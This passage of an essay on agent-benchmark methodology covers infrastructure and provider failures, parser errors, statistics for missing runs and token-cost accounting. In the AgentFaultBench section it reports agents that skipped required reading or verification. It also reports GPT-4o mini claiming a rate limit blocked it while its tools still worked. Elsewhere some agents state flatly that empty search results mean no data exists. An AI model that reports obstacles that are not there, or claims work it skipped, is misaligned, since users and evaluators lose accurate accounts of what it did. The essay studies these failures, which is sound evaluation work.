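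In another Terminal-Bench task, *caffe-cifar-10*, the container showed more processor cores than its memory could support, so an agent that used them all to build the software in parallel ran out of memory. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai fixed this by limiting the number of visible cores. Using every available core is normal practice, so the crash is weak evidence about the agent's skill.

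Resource limits matter less on other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and gave the containers up to five times the usual memory, which raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction across the company's own models, but it didn't rigorously test other developers' models.

Anthropic recommends setting a ceiling above the guaranteed amount, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this ceiling was three times the recommended amount. Anthropic also advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under three points unless the evaluators used matching, documented setups.

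For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. This is better than classifying timeouts one by one, because few timeouts occur.

The remaining errors are mostly refusals and replies that exceed the output limit, and more memory doesn't fix either. Claude Sonnet 5 often had trouble staying within the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard evaluation, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the Terminal-Bench team hadn't switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens. Both the model's unusual wordiness and the evaluators' unnecessarily low limit contributed to the problem. Something similar happened in MANGO Arena, where DeepSeek's hidden reasoning used up its output allowance.

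Benchmarks differ in how they treat refusals. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because of them, which helps the models that refused. *ORBIT-Q* (2026), a benchmark of quantum programming, treats safety classifiers as part of the agent system under test. That makes sense for a company that will buy the model with its classifiers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can program would prefer to leave out runs that ended in a refusal.

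### One model at 15 providers

A model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. In December 2025, the research organization Epoch AI published a test of several open models through different API providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The test involved no agent, but agents rely on the same APIs. Epoch AI averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted any remaining API error as a wrong answer.

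The chart covers 15 providers, all nominally serving the same model, GLM-4.6. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the scores at around 80% for Together and Fireworks but below 40% for Mancer and AtlasCloud.

Epoch AI found these faults across the models it tested:

| Fault | Providers named | What reaches the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | An error |
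| Empty or cut-off replies below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) | An incomplete reply |
| Lower output limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | A reply that stops early |
| No answer within ten minutes | none | A timeout |
| Endless repetition until the token limit | none | A long, useless reply |

A harness can detect a rate limit from the error, but a reply that stops early may look like a wrong answer, because the text arrives normally and lacks only a conclusion. The published scores don't show how much each fault lowered them, so the low scores could come mainly from rate limits at one provider and from incomplete replies at another.

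In a small comparison, a model served by Fireworks scored about 80% when called directly, but calls through OpenRouter returned rate-limit errors and incomplete replies. The problem therefore lay somewhere in the route, such as OpenRouter's software or its quota with Fireworks, not in the model.

Epoch AI doesn't normally count API errors as wrong answers. For its public benchmark results, it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in what it calls pathological cases. Rerunning removes rate-limit errors, but an evaluator has no reason to rerun a truncated reply unless the harness detects that it is incomplete. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, stored partial replies as complete when the connection closed without a stated reason for the reply ending.

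Incomplete replies do more harm in agent evaluations, where one run makes many calls and some harnesses end it at the first unreadable message.

Evaluators can test a provider by running the official model weights on their own machines and comparing the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this for three open models in August 2026. On a set of 250 hard questions, the GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the self-hosted copy. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the self-hosted copy, so a low score at one of them would more likely be due to the model than to the provider.

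Sometimes the provider, the harness and the model all contribute to a failure. *Chutes GLM-4.6 GPQA Diamond* (jondurbin, 2025) lists the settings that the provider Chutes used for this model. They cap ordinary replies at 8,192 tokens but streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, at 65,536. With streaming, the model scored 81%, the same as its developer reports. The test appears to come from Chutes itself, so it is weak evidence of the provider's quality. If a harness had asked for ordinary replies, the lower cap would presumably have cut off the model's longer answers. That failure would have depended on the provider's cap, the harness's choice of request and the model's tendency to reason at length.

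### Replies that the parser can't read

Parser failures are the hardest to assign because the model, the instructions, the token limit and the parser all affect whether a reply is readable. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows in an experiment that assigning these failures differently can also change the result completely.

Rahman gave the model GLM-5.2 sixty cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case went through three steps: a decision, an audit of the decision, and an escalation step for problems. Rahman ran each case once with clean evidence and three times with evidence that was compressed, incomplete or contradictory. This made 720 planned calls, of which 250 produced no readable output. Seven of these were connection errors or timeouts, and the other 243 were replies that the parser rejected.

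With clean evidence, 85 of 180 planned calls gave a readable reply, and all 85 counted as successes. The success rate is therefore 47% if the other 95 calls count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a success required only that the reply was readable and that the model itself judged the result valid.

The model was able to use the required format, since it did so in 470 calls. Oddly, 71% of the calls with degraded evidence gave readable replies, compared with 47% of those with clean evidence. Rahman suggests that degraded evidence may leave the model less to express but didn't test this. A low token limit, faulty JSON (a common format for structured data) or an overly strict parser could also explain the failures. The published data doesn't include the raw replies, so nobody else can identify the cause.

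The records in Gupta (2026), *AgentFaultBench*, make it much clearer whether a failure came from the agent or its surroundings. Agents had to create an issue and a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while the harness injected tool errors. They also had to read certain files, verify their work and finish with a short JSON message containing the issue number, the report's location and confirmation that they had verified the result.

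Of 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final message. Only one failed on the format alone, which an overly strict parser might explain. In the other 317, the agent had also left out required work: 311 agents skipped required reading, and six did the reading but did not verify the final state. The harness accepted the confirmation only after a real check.

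The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so an agent could create both correctly without reading the source files. A user who needs only the finished report might accept those 318 runs despite the missing work, but a user who relies on the verification wouldn't. Gupta reports both measures, which is better than choosing one, but outsiders can't check the classification because the code and full records aren't public.

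Gupta also left 61 infrastructure interruptions and four ambiguous runs as unknown instead of assigning them to a category. This made the results less certain. One comparison tested whether advice after an error helped GPT-4.1 more than a neutral reminder did. The observed difference was 1.06 points in favor of advice, but depending on the missing outcomes, it could be anything from −4.63 to +11.11.

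A format requirement is part of the task if the agent has been told about it and a result in any other format would be useless. A payment system that accepts only JSON can't process a paragraph of prose, however accurate. Lin and colleagues count invalid tool calls as the agent's failures, which is reasonable if the harness documents its format and correctly parses every call that follows it.

A requirement is an artefact of the harness if the evaluator could change it without changing the job. Artificial Analysis found that the model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a set of 500 function calls when run through some providers, compared with 37% when Artificial Analysis ran its own copy. It attributes such gaps to differences in how providers read and format tool calls. A benchmark of the model shouldn't count this loss against the model, but a company that plans to use one of those providers should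 take it into account.

The small Nemotron model on AGIBenchmark remains a borderline case because many of its unparsed tool calls were also incomplete, so a more tolerant parser wouldn't have recovered them all. Evaluators can count how many it would recover by running it on the saved text. They would have to do this for every agent, since fixing the format for only one would give it an advantage.

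Some requirements appear only in the grader. Shi and colleagues found a task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, whose tests check for particular labels and log messages that the instructions never mention. A correct solution fails these tests without causing an error, so an evaluator who reviews only crashed runs won't notice the problem. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks as broken.

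An evaluator can repair such a task by stating the requirement or by relaxing the test. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai usually stated the requirement when repairing Terminal-Bench tasks, while they themselves more often relaxed the test to avoid giving away part of the solution. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50% after repairs mainly to the graders. Most of the earlier failures on those tasks had looked like ordinary wrong answers.

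### Misleading error codes

Web services attach a number to each response. By convention, 200 means success, 400 a faulty request, 429 too many requests, and 500 or above a problem on the server. Services don't always follow this convention, so the number alone isn't enough to blame the agent for a 400 or the surroundings for a 429.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to the APIs of 27 vendors that give agents access to data such as company records. One vendor responded to excessive traffic with a 400, the HTTP code for a bad request, and no explanation. A harness that relied on the code would have recorded a faulty call by the agent, although the evaluator had sent requests too quickly.

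The team waited four seconds between requests and repeated every request that returned a code in the 400s, since a request blocked by a rate limit should eventually succeed, while a faulty one should fail every time. Repeating requests works for searches but is risky for actions. If a refund request times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a repeat could pay the customer twice. Lin and colleagues therefore never repeat consequential actions automatically.

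A request can also fail when the service returns a code of 200. In one search for people by job level, the term "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none, both with a code of 200. When the request gave the company size in the wrong format, the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. An agent that reported zero or 160,884 would appear to have made a mistake.

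Li and colleagues then tested twelve models on a search field whose description gave only one example of an accepted term. In all 88 attempts, the model chose a term the service didn't recognize. After the researchers added the full list of terms to the tool's definition, this happened in none of 89 attempts. The models hadn't changed, so the failure belonged to the interface. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the vendors, but they released a record of every call so others can check the results.

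The agent is still responsible for what it does with a suspicious result. In 26 of the 94 longer runs that ended with an empty search, the agent stated flatly that no such people or companies existed. It would have served the user better by mentioning the doubt or searching again without the filter.

Even an accurate code may not identify the cause of a failure. In some *AgentFaultBench* runs, the harness injected a 429 rate-limit error that lasted one or five seconds. GPT-4o mini failed 20 times after receiving advice in cases where it succeeded after a neutral reminder. Each time, it made no further tool calls and reported that the rate limit had stopped it, although its tools were still available. The rate limit came from the harness, but the agent gave up. The advice may have encouraged this by telling it to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked.

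An agent can't respond to a rate limit at its model provider the way it can to a tool error, because its own model is unavailable. The harness should therefore record whether an error came from the model's API or from a tool.

### Evidence for assigning a failure

Evaluators need the trace for most of these decisions and a controlled rerun for some. They can also run a reference solution, which the benchmark's developers know to be correct. If it fails under the same limits, the agent is probably not the cause. The last column lists cases in which evaluators could disagree even with good evidence.

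| Failure | Evidence against the surroundings | Evidence against the agent | Cases that stay ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never starts | The trace contains no agent step, and other agents fail in the same container | The agent's software also fails in containers that meet its stated requirements | The container lacks a package that only one agent needs |
| Container runs out of memory | The reference solution also fails, or a modest increase prevents the crash | The reference solution fits, and memory use rises after the agent starts a heavy process | The agent uses every processor core that the container displays |
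| Run reaches the time limit | API calls are unusually slow, or every agent times out on the task | Calls are fast, but the agent repeats unproductive steps | A slow model works through a slow harness |
| Model provider returns an error | Unrelated requests fail at the same time | The agent sends a prompt above the documented limit | The agent's many parallel calls use up a shared quota |
| Reply is empty or cut off | The reply ends below the requested limit, and another copy of the model completes it | The model repeats itself until it reaches a generous limit | Hidden reasoning uses up a limit that the evaluator chose |
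| Parser can't read the reply | A second parser reads the saved text, or the instructions omit the format | The text breaks a stated format that the model uses correctly elsewhere | The call has an unexpected format and is also incomplete |
| Tool returns an error | The same request works later | The same request fails every time and breaks the tool's stated rules | The agent gives up after a brief rate limit |
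| Tool reports success but returns wrong data | The tool ignores a valid request, or a clearer definition prevents the failure | The agent ignores terms listed in the tool's definition | The agent accepts a suspicious empty result |
| Refusal or safety block | The evaluator's gateway disables the product's usual fallback model | The model itself declines a harmless task | A classifier that customers also face stops the run |
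| Grader rejects the work or crashes | The reference solution fails, or the test checks an unstated requirement | The work breaks a stated requirement, and the reference solution passes | The agent has changed files that the grader needs |

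## Would the missing runs have scored like the rest?

An evaluator can know what caused a failure and still not know whether it is fair to drop the run. Suppose a provider cuts off every reply that takes longer than ten minutes. The provider is to blame, but if the interrupted runs would have failed more often than the others, leaving them out raises the agent's score.

### When the cause of a gap can be ignored

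Statisticians met this problem decades before anyone evaluated AI agents. Most articles on missing values simply assumed that the values were "missing at random" and ignored whatever had caused the gaps, as Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, pointed out. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin gave two conditions under which researchers can do this when they draw conclusions from a sample:

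- The missing data are missing at random. Given what the researchers did observe, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing values.
- The observed data are observed at random. The chance of a gap doesn't depend on the observed values either.

If both conditions hold, the data are missing as if by chance, and a plain average of the remaining data is fair. If only the first holds, the plain average can be wrong, but researchers can correct it with information they have. If the first fails, they need to make an assumption about the missing values.

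Here is an invented benchmark with 100 runs, half on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and half on hard tasks, where it succeeds 30% of the time. With no gaps, the agent would score 60%. Now 20 runs go missing in one of three ways:

| Lost runs | Scored-only score | Score after adjusting for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 60% | 60% |
| 20 on hard tasks, at random among them | 67.5% | 60% |
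| 20 successful runs, a third of those at each difficulty | 50% | 54% |

The adjusted score averages the easy and hard tasks separately, then weights each half as planned. This fully corrects the score in the second case, because the evaluator knows which task each lost run was attempting. Evaluators can make the same adjustment for individual tasks by first averaging each task's repetitions, as long as every task has at least one scored run.

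The third case, in which only successes go missing, is harder to imagine but could easily happen. Many test scripts stop at the first failed test, so only a correct program runs every test, and if it is slow it may exceed the grader's time limit. Adjusting for difficulty barely helps, and the 80 scored runs wouldn't reveal the problem because they don't include the lost outcomes. An evaluator would have to check the grader's logs or the files the agent left behind.

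### The size of the error

Let *m* be the share of planned runs without a score, *s* the success rate of the scored runs, and *u* the success rate that the missing runs would have had. The complete score is a weighted average of the two rates:

- complete score = (1 − *m*) × *s* + *m* × *u*

The scored-only score is *s*. Subtracting the complete score from it leaves its error:

- error of the scored-only score = *m* × (*s* − *u*)

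The all-planned score is (1 − *m*) × *s*, so it falls short of the complete score by *m* × *u*.

A score that leaves out missing runs is accurate if few runs are missing or if the missing runs would have scored like the rest. If 10% of runs are missing and their success rate would have been 30 percentage points lower than that of the other runs, the score is 3 points too high. If only 1% are missing, it is 0.3 points too high.

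The all-planned score is exactly right only if every missing run would have failed. It is more accurate than the scored-only score if the missing runs would have succeeded less than half as often as the scored ones. Agent A in the earlier example had a scored-only score of 60% and lost 10% of its runs, so its all-planned score was 54%. If 30% of the lost runs would have succeeded, its complete score would have been 57%, halfway between the two.

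Halving the success rate is a large drop, so I would not expect most infrastructure failures to meet this condition. Even the puzzles that o3 left unanswered in ARC Prize's test didn't quite meet it. The later score implies that o3 would have solved about 48% of them, compared with 82% of those it answered. This comparison only concerns how well an agent performs without interruptions. The all-planned score needs no correction as a measure of how often users get a result.

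### Worst-case bounds

Evaluators who don't know *u* can still work out how much it could matter. According to *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), the economist Charles Manski first derived worst-case bounds of this kind in 1990. He was studying the effect of a treatment, and because nobody can observe how untreated people would have fared with it, he assigned them all the lowest possible outcome and then the highest. *Partial identification and missing data* (2017), a textbook chapter based on Manski's later books, uses missing outcomes as the starting point for the method.

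For an agent that either succeeds or fails, the lowest possible value of *u* is 0 and the highest is 1. With *k* successes among *n* scored cells and *N* planned cells, the bounds are:

- lower bound = *k* / *N*
- upper bound = (*k* + *N* − *n*) / *N*

The lower bound is the all-planned score, and the distance between the bounds is the missing share. Agent A had 54 successes and ten missing cells, so its complete score lies between 54% and 64%. Agent B had 57 successes and two missing cells, so its score lies between 57% and 59%. The complete results could fall anywhere from B ahead by five points to A ahead by seven, so the counts don't determine which agent did better on these tasks.

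The ranking depends on how the missing runs would have scored. A needs four successes in its ten missing runs to take the lead if both of B's missing runs would have failed, and six if both would have succeeded. A succeeded in 60% of its other runs, so an evaluator who could show that its missing runs were at least as likely to succeed would have a good case for ranking A first. If A had mostly lost runs on tasks that it otherwise fails, B would be the better choice.

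Running a larger evaluation doesn't narrow the bounds. With a million planned cells and the same 90% coverage, A's range would still be ten points wide. Evaluators can narrow it by recovering runs or adding a defensible assumption. For example, if they assume the missing runs would have succeeded no more often than the scored ones, the upper bound falls to the score computed from the scored runs alone. A's range is then 54% to 60% and B's is 57% to about 58%, so either could still rank higher.

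Even wide bounds can settle the question when the effect is large. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short hint helped a security agent find a piece of information that it needed later. They planned 276 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash: 92 with the hint, 92 with a message of the same length but no useful content, and 92 with no message. The same software error ended seven runs, five with the uninformative message, two with no message and none with the hint.

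Among the 87 complete pairs, the agent found the information 83 times with the hint and 57 times with the empty message. Shao and colleagues then calculated the *p*-value twice, assuming first that the agent would have found the information in all five lost runs, then in none. It was below 0.00001 both times. The lost runs fell unevenly across the two conditions, but five were too few to close a gap of 30 percentage points.

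### Reruns that keep the bias

Rerunning the lost cells brings coverage to 100% but doesn't always remove the bias, because the new run may differ from the one it replaces. The bounds may therefore still be needed.

Suppose an agent makes 400 runs on similar tasks. Half happen to take a short route and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half take a long route and succeed 40% of the time. The provider cuts off half of the long runs, regardless of how they were going.

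| | Short route | Long route, finished | Long route, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 160 | 40 | 40 if they had finished |

Without interruptions, the agent would have succeeded 240 times, or 60%. The evaluator sees 200 successes in 300 scored runs and can report any of the following:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| All-planned score | 50% |
| Scored-only score | 66.7% |
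| Rerun until every cell has a score | 66.7% |
| Worst-case bounds | 50% to 75% |

The reruns don't help because the agent chooses its route again. Of the 100 reruns, 50 take the short route and 40 of those succeed. The other 50 take the long route, and the provider cuts off 25 of them. The 25 that finish include 10 successes. That makes 50 successes in 75 finished reruns, or 66.7%, the same rate as before, and each further round gives the same rate. Two thirds of the scored runs have taken the short route, although the agent takes it only half the time.

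Reruns can also make the worst-case bounds wrong. After one round of reruns, the evaluator has 250 successes and 25 empty cells, so the bounds are 62.5% and 68.75%, which exclude the correct figure of 60%. The error arises from counting the 75 replacement results as results of the original runs. The usual safeguards for reruns would not prevent it, so evaluators should calculate worst-case bounds from the first attempts, even if they use reruns for the headline score.

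Two other methods would give the right answer here. If the harness can resume an interrupted run from its last saved step, the run stays on its long route, and the 40 missing successes appear in the results. If it can't, the evaluator can use the traces to score each route separately. Only long runs are ever cut off, so the 100 lost runs belong with the 100 long runs that finished. Giving each route its original weight of one half yields 60%. In Rubin's terms, the scores are missing at random once the evaluator takes the route into account, which is possible only if the harness kept the traces of the lost runs.

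#### Whether real runs behave this way

The routes are invented, but agents do take different routes through the same task by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a task from Django, a web framework. Both runs used a temperature of zero; temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, and then the model's reasoning continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

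Long runs are also more likely to be lost to outages, even when outages hit calls at random. If each call to the provider has a 0.2% chance of ending the run, a run of 20 calls has about a 4% chance of being lost and a run of 200 calls has a 33% chance. Dropping lost runs is safe if all runs are equally likely to be lost, which is doubtful for any agent whose runs vary a lot in length.

Some published records suggest that the long runs would have failed more often. In MAESTRO, a benchmark of agents that work in teams, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run 11,586, according to Masters and colleagues. In the logs of the theorem prover COPRA, 27.4% of attempts with two or three steps succeeded, compared with 7.6% of those with four to seven. But both comparisons mix easy and hard problems, so they don't test whether long runs do worse than short ones on the same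 task. Reruns of a single task are biased only if they do, because the task's difficulty doesn't change between runs.

Evaluators who run each task several times can test this by comparing the scores of long and short runs within each task. They should be careful, though, about filling in a missing run with the result of another repetition. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with the scaffold it was trained on, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. So on more than a third of the tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Because a single result is often luck, the average of several repetitions is a more reasonable estimate for a missing run.

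### Interrupted games on ARC-AGI-3

In one study of harnesses written by AI models, the missing data did not look random. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had language models write harnesses, in this case software for playing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small video games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model wrote a harness, received the records of five practice games and revised the harness twice. They repeated this 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on 20 other games that the models couldn't use for their revisions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finishing levels in few moves.

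Two revisions raised the average score on these games from 24.54 to 27.34, a gain of 2.80 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no effect on average.

The evaluation needed 2,130 attempts to fill 2,025 planned games. Of the 105 extra attempts, 49 ended in a recorded provider failure, including 42 HTTP 504 errors, which occur when one server waits too long for another. The evaluation's validation checks blocked another 11, and the other 45 stopped for no recorded reason. Every game eventually got a score, so coverage was 100%.

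Lehmann and Vahdati instead examined the 44 games in which an attempt had stopped without explanation or the counted attempt had started again from scratch. Seven of the 27 harnesses had such a game in their first or final version. They recalculated the gain in several ways:

| Treatment of the affected games | Average gain on the 20 games |
|---|---|
| Use all recorded scores | 2.80 |
| Leave out the affected games | 2.56 |
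| Leave out the seven affected harnesses | 1.02 |
| Let each affected score be anything from 0 to 100 | −0.21 to 6.46 |

Leaving out the seven harnesses removes almost two thirds of the gain, because all seven had improved, by an average of about 7.9 points. Only 15 of the 27 harnesses improved, so if interruptions had affected seven at random, the chance that all seven had improved would be less than 1%. This calculation is slightly too simple because it treats the interruptions as independent, and harnesses built on the same model probably had the same outages. Still, Lehmann and Vahdati were right to conclude that the excluded harnesses were not missing at random.

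The records don't explain the pattern. A harness that gets further in a game may make more calls and so run into more failures, but nobody has tested this. The pattern is the opposite of the one in o3's results, where the unanswered puzzles were harder than the rest. Excluding interrupted work would have made the revisions look worse here, so evaluators can't assume that it always makes an agent look better.

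The worst-case bounds are 6.67 points apart, more than twice the measured gain, although few scores were affected. These came from 10 of the 540 test games played with the first versions (1.9%) and 26 of the 540 played with the final versions (4.8%). The two missing shares add up in a comparison because one side could have done as badly as possible and the other as well as possible. For Agents A and B, missing shares of 10% and 2% leave a range of 12 points for the difference between them.

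These bounds are deliberately harsh. The affected games have scores, and a game restarted after a failure probably gives a fair result in most cases. Dropping only the affected games changes the gain by just a quarter of a point. I would give that result more weight than the 1.02, which comes from discarding 20 games for every harness with at least one affected game. But the gain is so small that whether the range includes zero depends on how a few dozen games are treated.

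### Missing patches and ordinary variation

The SWE-bench Verified comparison by Masters and colleagues, in which leaving out missing patches cut Agentless's lead over SWE-agent from 15.6 to 13.3 points, is less delicate. Both leads fit 116 solved tasks out of 500 for SWE-agent, which had 50 missing patches, and 194 for Agentless, which had 4. This gives the following scores:

| | SWE-agent | Agentless |
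|---|---|---|
| All-planned score | 23.2% | 38.8% |
| Scored-only score | 25.8% | 39.1% |
| Worst-case bounds | 23.2% to 33.2% | 38.8% to 39.6% |

Almost all of the change comes from SWE-agent, which was missing more patches. The ranges don't overlap, so Agentless would still have solved more tasks even if all of SWE-agent's missing patches had been correct. The missing patches therefore don't matter to someone who only wants to choose between the two, but they make the size of Agentless's lead uncertain. It could be as small as 5.6 points.

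A shift of 2.3 points is also about as large as the chance difference between two evaluations. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a token.

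If each of two agents has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has one of about 2.1. Most readers would therefore be wrong to draw conclusions from a lead of two points between single evaluations, whether or not any runs are missing. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many evaluations of each agent researchers need to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

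| Real difference | Least variable agent | Median | Most variable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Lehmann and Vahdati found more variation on ARC-AGI-3. They ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, and its score ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a standard deviation of 3.99. An average over 20 games with partial credit is less stable than an average over 500 programming tasks.

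Repeating the evaluations reduces the error from chance but not the error from missing runs. With nine evaluations of each agent, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores falls from 2.1 to 0.7 points. If the provider keeps cutting off the same kind of run, the bias stays the same, and the narrower margin of error makes the wrong figure look more certain. The bias reaches 1.5 points, the typical standard deviation of a single evaluation, when 5% of runs are missing and those runs would have succeeded 30 percentage points less often than the rest. When fewer than 1% of runs are missing, chance is nearly always the larger source of error in a single evaluation. Missing runs can easily matter more than chance at the 10% that Agent A lost, or the 27% that Buchanan and colleagues filtered out of their Terminal-Bench data.

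Agents A and B have both problems. Scores vary more when there are fewer tasks. With 100 tasks instead of 500 and otherwise similar behavior, each agent's score would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. B's three-point lead on all planned cells and A's 1.8-point lead on scored cells are both well below that. Recovering all 12 missing runs would show which agent did better on that occasion, but the order could still change if someone ran the evaluation again.

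## Which tokens, costs and delays belong to a run?

An evaluator may exclude a crashed run from the score, but has still paid for its tokens and waited for it to end. If the report also excludes failed runs from its cost and time figures, the agent looks cheaper and faster than it is.

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that researchers can't compare agents by accuracy alone. They tested three published agents against simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method has the same model write a program up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stops when a program passes the example tests. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the best published agent's. Of the published agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this method, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers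 that introduced these agents gave running cost as a headline figure.

The argument still holds, even though the models in that comparison are long outdated. When an agent can check its own answers, its developers can raise its score by paying for more attempts, so the score and the cost have to cover the same attempts. Some of the same researchers later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tracks the cost of its runs. However, Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited eight agent benchmark papers and gave none of them credit for reporting cost.

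### Five kinds of tokens

Agents use far more tokens than the length of their conversations suggests, because the harness usually sends the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a run makes 20 calls to the model. The first has 2,000 input tokens, and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before. The last call has 21,000 input tokens, but the 20 calls together have 230,000. Either number could appear in a paper as "tokens used".

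Providers avoid most of the repeated work with a prompt cache. They save the model's intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them if the next prompt begins the same way. An evaluator therefore needs to record five kinds of tokens:

- Uncached input, which the provider processes at the ordinary input price.
- Cache reads, or cached tokens, which the provider has already processed and bills at a discount.
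- Cache writes, which the provider processes and saves for later calls, often at a higher price than ordinary input.
- Visible output, including text and tool calls.
- Reasoning tokens, which the provider bills as output even if it hides the text.

Prompt-caching prices differ by model. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes of storage and twice the ordinary price for an hour. Cache reads cost a tenth of the ordinary price on most Anthropic models and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary price for cache writes stored for at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Reads cost a tenth or a twentieth of the ordinary price.

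In the 20-call example, each call can read the previous prompt from the cache, so 209,000 of the 230,000 tokens are cache reads and 21,000 are writes. At an ordinary price of $3 per million tokens, with five-minute storage and reads at a tenth of the price, the input costs $0.14, compared with $0.69 without a cache.

OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the output total, according to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A model that uses 3,000 tokens to reason and 300 to answer therefore has about 3,300 output tokens. A harness that adds the 3,000 again counts them twice and overstates the cost. A harness that reads only the output total gets the total and the cost right and omits only the separate reasoning count, although Masters and colleagues list such harnesses as under-reporting.

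Token counts from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because each company splits text in its own way. Masters and colleagues put the systematic difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods at about 10%. Some tools estimate token counts with a separate program instead of using the provider's figures. Langfuse, which makes a tool for recording model calls, warns that the available program is inaccurate for Claude 3 models and asks users to send the counts from the API response.

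### Two meanings of "input tokens"

OpenAI's input count includes cache reads and writes, while Anthropic's excludes both. xAI counts input tokens the same way as OpenAI. In the example in xAI's *Prompt Caching*, 98 of the 125 input tokens came from the cache, and 48 output tokens bring the total to 173. Google also includes cached tokens in its input count.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has rules meant to settle the difference. Developers who follow its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* should include all cached tokens in the main input count and record cache reads and writes in separate fields. If a provider doesn't supply such a total, the recording software should add up the parts. The standard also requires an error type whenever a call fails, so a failed call gets its own record. But this part of the standard still has the status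 "Development", and tools that already use an older version are supposed to keep it as their default, so two tools that follow OpenTelemetry may follow different versions.

Some software doesn't record the categories. The Python version of one Microsoft project sent only total input and output token counts to OpenTelemetry, without the details on caching and reasoning, until a change that eavanvalkenburg (2026) proposed in June.

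Take one call with 1,000 uncached and 9,000 cached input tokens:

| | Main input count | Separate count of cache reads | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, xAI | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenTelemetry | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 + 9,000 |

With illustrative prices of $3 per million for uncached input and $0.30 for cached input, which Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correct cost is 1,000 × $0.000003 plus 9,000 × $0.0000003, or $0.0057. Harnesses can get it wrong in several ways:

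| Calculation | Input cost |
|---|---|
| Each kind of token at its own price | $0.0057 |
| All 10,000 tokens at full price | $0.0300 |
| All 10,000 at full price, plus the 9,000 cached tokens again at the cached price | $0.0327 |
| Only Anthropic's main input count | $0.0030 |

The second and third results are more than five times too high, and the last is too low by almost half. Charging cached tokens at full price causes a larger error when the cache discount is larger. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $0.20, the same call costs $0.0098, but a harness that ignored the cache would report $0.0800, more than eight times as much.

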